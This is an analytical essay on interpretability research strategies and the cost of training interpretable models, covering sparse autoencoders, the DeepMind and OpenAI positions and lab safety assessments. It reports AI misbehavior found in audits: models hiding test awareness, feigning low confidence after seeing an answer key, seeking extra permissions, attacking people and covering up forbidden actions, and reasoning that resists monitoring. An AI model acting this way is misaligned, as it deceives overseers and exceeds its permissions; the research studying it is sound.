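Anthropic's failed experiments only partly explain the turn to autoencoders. Other researchers had independently tried autoencoders in response to the toy-model paper, and Bricken and colleagues cite their interim reports.

In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling autoencoders to larger models and doing basic research on how they work. It also released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the company's Gemma models.

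The DeepMind team later judged much of this work harshly. Its leader, Nanda (2025), wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had been trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, and it found designs that did so. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the team couldn't tell what a given reduction in error would let an autoencoder do. The researchers learned more when they began asking whether autoencoders helped with particular tasks.

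### Google DeepMind lowers the priority of autoencoders

In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment." Their best-known reason was that linear probes had beaten sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent. They called this disheartening but not enough on its own to justify changing direction. They also weighed other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, the known faults of autoencoders, and the lack of convincing successes. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

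Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who worked on the DeepMind study, also worked with Kantamneni and colleagues on one of the other negative results. Bias against autoencoders is unlikely to explain these results, however. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe repeatedly finding promising results that disappeared once they had built a strong enough simple method for comparison, and they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win."

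DeepMind's researchers reduced their work on autoencoders but kept using them as a tool, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main faults. They encouraged others to study those faults or find ways to train autoencoders with less compute. Their next projects were comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. None of these involved training models to be interpretable, so the team did not shift its effort to the other strategy.

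Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed what the probing experiment showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that isn't about autoencoders. He also thought that when a method unrelated to interpretability beats an autoencoder, researchers should lower their expectations of interpretability in general.

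A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. Another researcher said that autoencoders, like clustering, could make partial sense of activations but wouldn't reveal the model's true features. Marks agreed and said he had always used them this way, but he realized that many people had seen them as a step toward "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a nearly complete and accurate list of a model's features. He conceded that those people had good reason to be disappointed. Hope for enumerative safety had motivated much of the 2022 work on superposition.

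Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in cases where researchers want to remove something from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, his group used autoencoder features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They did this without any examples labeled by gender. He acknowledged that the task was a weaker test than he had thought, because simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too.

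### OpenAI returns to training

In November 2025, Leo Gao's team at OpenAI took up the strategy of avoiding superposition in training, which Anthropic had rejected two years earlier, but with sparse weights instead of sparse activations. Gao and colleagues explained that existing methods first learn a new set of features and then look for circuits among them. These circuits are easy to read because the features hide complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism. Weight-sparse training was meant to remove the need to learn a separate set of features first.

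Gao, who had led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, kept using decomposition alongside sparse training. The bridges his team built from sparse models to ordinary ones rely on a kind of autoencoder.

### The pragmatic position

At the start of December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues) that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead pick a concrete safety goal, find a task on today's models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first.

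Their main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers told the model in one prompt that it was being tested and in another that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This needed only one pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

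The example shows that a simple method can be useful, but the 8% is hard to interpret because, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, steering may have revealed how the model behaves outside tests or caused the bad behavior as a side effect. They also mention that several other steering vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. The measured behavior therefore depends partly on which vector the researchers choose.

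The team said it changed direction because more capable models now show behavior worth studying directly, such as scheming or cheating on tasks, and because complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. Features can be spread over several layers, and dictionaries left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part did. The team recognized some progress on models trained to be interpretable but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models. It also holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to larger models. By that standard, work on OpenAI's small models trained on Python code would need an unusually strong justification.

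The argument depends partly on timing. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they think there is a substantial chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within two to five years. They admit that readers confident that AGI is much further away won't share all of their urgency, but they think frequent feedback speeds up research in any case.

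Two kinds of result would count against the position of Nanda and colleagues. First, an elaborate method, perhaps from work on reverse-engineering, might clearly beat simple methods on a good proxy task, which the team says it would welcome. Second, simple methods that worked on today's tasks might fail on later models. The team warns that a lie detector might catch only open admissions such as "I should lie now" and so score perfectly on a benchmark while missing strategic deception.

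A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. These examples are fair, but they don't help anyone decide which of today's many theoretical projects to fund. *A Pragmatic Vision* also leaves some room for such work, letting researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, before they have to find a task that confirms their findings. That is far too short for a program like weight-sparse training, which had no demonstrated practical use after its first paper.

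### The ambitious position

In the same month, Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He described this as his personal view, not OpenAI's. He compared simple methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger lets the programmer see many wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that understanding why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will fail, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

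As evidence of progress, Gao compared the weight-sparse models with a 2022 circuit for indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and didn't explain the MLP layers. The weight-sparse models needed about half a dozen channels and neurons for behavior that he considered roughly as complex. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the earlier circuit came from an existing model, whereas OpenAI trained its models to have small circuits. Gao acknowledged this but guessed that researchers could extend the techniques to existing models.

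Gao argued that researchers can get useful feedback without practical tasks, and proposed two measures of understanding. To test features, researchers would write an explanation of when each one fires, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and run the model on the predictions to see how much performance it loses. To test circuits, they would use causal scrubbing, a strict test that Gao and his colleagues had said their own circuits would not pass. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He wanted them to move gradually to stricter measures and produce a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-1 (2018), from which they would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

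This program's apparent progress is misleading if scores on the strict measures stay at zero after years of work, or if circuits look simple only because the tests are weak. Drori's finding that pruning can produce small circuits that misrepresent the full model is some evidence of the second problem, though it concerns the pruning method and not the sparse models themselves. The program would also lose much of its value if mechanisms found in small models did not recur in large ones.

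A commenter questioned whether the goal was coherent, since an AI system takes in much of the detail of the world and no person could understand it completely. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would change it. If the goal is only a well-supported answer, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted researchers to pursue most of these projects, so the disagreement was more about the goal than about what to do next.

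Another commenter defended the ambitious position by arguing that simple methods work only for a limited time. If developers use a detector to train a model, they reward the model for hiding whatever the detector measures. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would make it easier to fix the cause of a problem.

Nanda and Gao both want regular evidence that research is working, but they would accept different evidence. DeepMind's researchers would judge even reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks. If a sparse model's circuits passed causal scrubbing, Gao would consider it a major success, while Nanda would consider it promising but still want evidence that it was useful.

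### New directions in 2026

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published that December alongside a method called Predictive Concept Decoders, argued that the pragmatic and ambitious visions each missed something. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, aimed to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director called this "an ambitious bet" and expected the organization to grow rapidly.

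Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued together in 2025 that studying activations in isolation may be doomed, then went in different directions. Chughtai co-authored DeepMind's pragmatic post, while Bushnaq was the first author of Goodfire's 2026 work on decomposing weights. Lee Sharkey, who had been among the first to try sparse autoencoders on superposition, also turned to weights, moving from one post-hoc method to another.

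Others continued to build interpretability into the model. Mack and colleagues published the ParityTransformer in 2026, and Guide Labs built Steerling-8B around named concepts. Goodfire, which also works on post-hoc methods, describes a further aim called *intentional design*, in which researchers use interpretability to steer training. Its essay argues that developers currently see what training has done only dimly and after the fact, and can't steer it reliably. Intentional design would combine the two strategies, because what researchers learned from a model's internals would influence what training produced next.

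Some work has given up on listing features. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, notes that not all autoencoder features are interpretable or useful. It suggests either rethinking the basic units of analysis or letting people question and edit models in ordinary language. One method for questioning models trains a second language model to take in the first model's activations and answer questions about them. A user can ask what the first model is considering without knowing which features are active. But the answers may be guesses, and it is hard to check how the second model reached them.

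### What laboratories used in safety assessments

Laboratories have mostly used post-hoc tools in their published safety assessments. Anthropic used steering vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it used three kinds of tool on Claude Mythos Preview, according to the description of the model's system card (the safety report published with it) in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*.

| Tool | What Anthropic examined | What it found |
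|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether the model recognized that it was in a test | It did so in 8–17% of cases |
| Sparse autoencoder | Attempts to gain extra permissions on its computer | Features for security risks and unsafe patterns were active |
| Activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another's activations | A case where the model came across an answer key | The model gave the right answer with low confidence so as not to look suspicious |

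The autoencoder helped Anthropic's researchers generate an explanation but didn't lead to an easy fix. When they suppressed the features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had been part of the reasoning that held it back.

The probe result also complicates the main example of the pragmatic position. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Astral Codex Ten points out that this result is consistent with two explanations: the model behaved well whether or not it recognized a test, or the intervention removed only part of its awareness. Anthropic also made the tests less obvious, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

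These assessments cover models that people use, none of which was trained to be interpretable. Anthropic's researchers had no interpretable version of the model to examine, so their use of post-hoc tools doesn't show that they considered those tools better in principle.

### How much effort went into each strategy

Announcements show what particular teams decided, but not how many people worked on each strategy. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. The estimate covers one approach in one year, so it can't show whether effort was rising or falling. The category is also loose, since the people listed under it include Sharkey, who is better known for decomposing weights, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Measuring a shift between strategies would require counting researchers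 or spending for each one in the same way over several years.

Astral Codex Ten writes that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the 2023 autoencoder results, but doesn't break the sum down by method. Smith and colleagues, who had spent much of the previous year working on autoencoders, speculated in 2025 that the field had invested too much in them, but gave no figures.

Surveys are also a poor measure of how many people work on a method, because the space they give it depends on where each survey draws the field's boundaries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) sorts 13 techniques into five categories, none of which covers models trained to be interpretable. Barez et al. (2026) give such models their own section, with five kinds of method, including sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention. They count interpretable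 designs as part of the ambitious approach, one of six they describe. The others include studying how abilities form during training, training models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis.

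## Cost, competition and whether frontier developers would adopt interpretable models

A developer has to choose an interpretable architecture before training starts, whereas anyone with the weights of a finished model can try to decompose it. The choice between the strategies may therefore depend more on whether a leading developer would ever train an interpretable model than on which strategy explains a network better. If none does, researchers could fully understand their own small models while the models people rely on stay unexplained.

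When Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU in 2022, they pointed out that anyone can make a model interpretable if performance doesn't matter, for example by replacing it with a linear regression. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, so a company that adopted a less efficient architecture would have to spend millions more to get equal performance. Elhage and colleagues called this "a tough sell", even for a dramatic gain in interpretability, though they thought a minor loss of performance might be worth a major gain.

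According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs rise 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, they would have risen more than 200-fold between the SoLU paper and late 2026. If an interpretable model costs eight times as much to train, interpretability adds $35 million to a $5 million training run and $7 billion to a $1 billion one. A competitor that doesn't pay for interpretability can spend the same money on a more capable model. A developer that trains an interpretable model also bears the whole cost, although much of the benefit of a better understood model goes to other people.

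Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models with their own method, or to explain existing frontier models completely.

Preserving performance doesn't guarantee adoption either. SoLU caused almost no loss in performance, but its interpretability benefit shrank in the largest model, and its developers moved on to other methods. A design therefore has to preserve performance and stay interpretable in large models.

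### Converting the tax into time

Developers have increased the compute they use to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate of November 2026, so it doubles every 5.2 months. An interpretability tax, written as a ratio of compute, then corresponds to a number of years of growth:

years = ln(tax) / ln(5)

The table's first two rows give the range Mack and colleagues estimated for the ParityTransformer, and the last two give the range Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse models.

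| Tax | Years at 5× growth | Years at 4× to 6× growth | Years at 3.6× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | 1.3 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.6 |
| 14× | 1.6 | 1.5–1.9 | 2.1 |
| 100× | 2.9 | 2.6–3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000× | 4.3 | 3.9–5.0 | 5.4 |

The third column uses Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate. The last column allows for a slowdown. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and it expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, probably near 2027, because longer runs don't make economic sense. Without that source of growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4), though developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

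A developer who trained a ParityTransformer with a given amount of compute would therefore get roughly the model that a dense run could have produced with the compute available 1.3 to 1.6 years earlier. The capability gap might be smaller, because the developer would also use the newest training methods, which the older dense model lacked, assuming these methods work equally well on the new architecture.

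The estimate is also rough because both groups measured their taxes on small models matched by prediction loss, which leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason at length. That training matters a great deal for frontier models. Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Nobody has measured how large the tax on an interpretable architecture would be during reasoning training.

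Training an interpretable model also takes more text. At the large ParityTransformer's ratio of 6.7, a developer who would train a dense model on 15 trillion tokens would need about 100 trillion for the interpretable one. The developer may not have that much good text, and money alone may not fix the shortage.

Developers also need compute to run their models. Suppose a developer uses as much compute to run a dense model over its lifetime as to train it. A large ParityTransformer takes about 8 times as much compute to train and perhaps 1.2 times as much to run, so its total is 4.6 times as high. If running the dense model takes three times as much compute as training it, the ParityTransformer's total is only 2.9 times as high. Heavier use therefore reduces the ParityTransformer's relative overhead, but not that of weight-sparse models, whose overhead is as high in use as in training.

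### Small interpretable models as research instruments

The adoption argument depends on the assumption that researchers can learn about a model only by examining that model. Gao and colleagues, however, proposed a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. If larger models reuse the circuit patterns found in this series, researchers would know what to look for in frontier models without any company having to sell an interpretable model.

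Even this would be expensive. By OpenAI's figures, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a weight-sparse equivalent would take roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. That is 6–60% of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods since 2020 should reduce the figure considerably. A ParityTransformer of the same ability would take less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute.

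There is a little evidence that lessons from sparse models carry over to dense ones. Gao and colleagues steered a four-layer dense model through its bridges to a sparse one. When they switched the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They also changed a channel that distinguishes lines starting with words like `while`, which end in a colon, from other lines. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

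The researchers trained this sparse model to match the dense one, so the results don't show that circuits in a separately trained sparse model recur in dense models. Gao and colleagues also report that the tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are mostly hard for dense models too, but this is weak evidence of shared circuits because some text is hard for any model. They acknowledge that very capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case small models would be a poor guide to them.

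### Narrow tasks and high-stakes uses

Researchers could also reduce the compute needed by explaining only part of a model's behavior. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model, connected to a frontier model by bridges, only on text relevant to one important subject, such as deception or refusing requests. They think the result could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. A narrow model needs less capacity, so making it sparse would take much less extra compute. But someone has to choose the text, and the model might deceive in situations they didn't think to include, which the explanation wouldn't cover.

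In other settings, customers may not need a frontier model. Elhage and colleagues mention earlier work on rule-based healthcare systems that people can easily read, and on networks whose output can only move in one direction as a given input rises. A lender could use such a network to guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. So some developers do accept limits on a model in exchange for being able to reason about it. But these models perform one task with a modest number of inputs, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept similar limits on a general-purpose assistant.

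### Efficiency and scale

Competition can push developers toward sparse designs that save money. Mack and colleagues cite research finding that mixture-of-experts models with many small experts saved more computation, relative to dense models, at larger scales. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons in such models tended to be less polysemantic than those in dense models, though part of the difference may come from their method. Developers might therefore get some interpretability at no extra cost.

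However, the savings depend on experts that many tokens share, and interpretable features are often rare, so the goals of speed and interpretability overlap only in part. A company that designs its experts for speed would tend to give each one a broad mixture of work, like the experts that Lasy and colleagues found covering many unrelated subjects.

An interpretable architecture could also offset some of its disadvantages by making other work easier. A ParityTransformer has a short list of active features for each token, so a developer could build an index from features to the training documents that contain them. To trace a strange behavior to its source, the developer would look up the features involved instead of scanning the whole training set. So far, searches with these features have had low precision, so the index is more a convenience than a reason to adopt the architecture.

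The tax may also shrink as models grow. The ParityTransformer's token ratio fell from 9.4 to 6.7 between the smaller and larger models tested. If that trend continued, the ratio would be about 2 at a trillion parameters. With the 1.2-fold slowdown per token, the tax would then be 2.4, or about six months of compute growth. A trillion parameters is almost 800 times the size of the larger model tested, so this estimate only illustrates how much the tax depends on the trend.

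The true decline may be steeper, because the small ParityTransformer had a slightly higher loss than its dense counterpart and the large one had a slightly lower loss. At equal loss, the ratio would have been higher for the small model and lower for the large one. But a lower ratio is useful only if the model stays interpretable, which has been a problem for both SoLU and weight-sparse models at larger sizes.

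### Rules, audits and agreed slowdowns

A rule that bound every leading developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of interpretable models, though they would still be more expensive. The rule's effect would depend on whether it limited compute or capability. A cap on training compute would discourage interpretable models, because they would need 8 to 14 times as much of it as equally capable dense ones. A cap on capability would leave developers with spare compute, which they could use to make the permitted models interpretable.

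If an agreement slowed compute growth to twofold a year, a compute overhead of 8–14× would correspond to 3 to 3.8 years of growth, so a developer that alone chose an interpretable architecture would take longer to catch up with any given dense model. If all developers stopped at their current level, however, the dense models they had to match would stop improving, and they could use the time to train interpretable equivalents.

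Auditors can apply post-hoc tools to ordinary models, so audits don't necessarily create demand for interpretable ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes tests for dangerous capabilities that its own Responsible Scaling Policy required. The interpretability work was part of a separate alignment assessment, and Anthropic describes it as an experiment with practical tools. An audit rule would favor interpretable architectures only if it required something that post-hoc tools can't provide, such as a nearly complete account of the features a model uses.

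### What post-hoc tools cost and how laboratories use them

A developer can do post-hoc analysis in small amounts. Training the encoder of GPT-4's autoencoder took an estimated 1.3 × 10²² operations, less than 0.003% of the compute that went into Grok 4. The developer must also run the model to collect activations. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, running it on 40 billion takes about 0.1% of the training compute. These figures cover one layer and an incomplete dictionary. Templeton and colleagues expected a complete dictionary of every layer to take more compute than training the model, so a complete post-hoc analysis would also add a lot of compute. Unlike training an interpretable model, though, post-hoc analysis can be stopped early and still give the developer something to use.

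Newer tools take more compute. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from the description, rewarding accurate rebuilding. Writing a 100-token description takes about 100 times as much compute as the model used to process the token being described. That equals the lower estimate of the overhead of running weight-sparse models, but describing activations adds this compute only for the tokens someone wants to examine. Describing one token in 1,000 would add about 10% to the compute needed to run the model, whereas an interpretable model's overhead applies to every token.

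Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with independent methods. They also tested the tool on a model deliberately made to misbehave. Automated investigators did better with the descriptions than without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

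The same model's assessment used three other post-hoc tools: attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary, reports that for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the output. The autoencoder's training data came from a snapshot of the model taken during its later training. Because it covered only one layer, the autoencoder could have missed behavior that depended on others.

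These tools also meet a need that arises after training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude models had attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking." The team also worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less over time. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

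This makes it more valuable to read a model's activations, which could in principle strengthen the case for interpretable architectures. But after an incident, developers urgently need to understand one particular model, and tools that work on that model give the quickest answer. An interpretable replacement would take months to train and might not misbehave in the same way. All the detailed examples here come from Anthropic, so they don't show how much other companies rely on such tools.

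### Whether ordinary models need changing

The adoption argument would matter much less if ordinary networks were already readable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discusses a claim to this effect by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In*. Cammarata argues that the polysemantic neurons in early studies were caused by ordinary, mostly fixable problems rather than by superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with smaller related ones. A pole is apparently one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative would count as two clean poles.

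If this holds up, a developer would have much less reason to pay for an interpretable architecture, because the dense model would already provide most of the benefit. But "one main job" is a weaker standard than one meaning, because it allows some use of weak activations, which is where the SoLU models seemed to keep their hidden features. The blog post also cautions that the apparent rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. A fairer test would apply the same audit to a dense model and a ParityTransformer of equal ability, remove everything the descriptions don't cover, and compare how much each model's loss rises. The difference would show what a developer gets for the extra cost.
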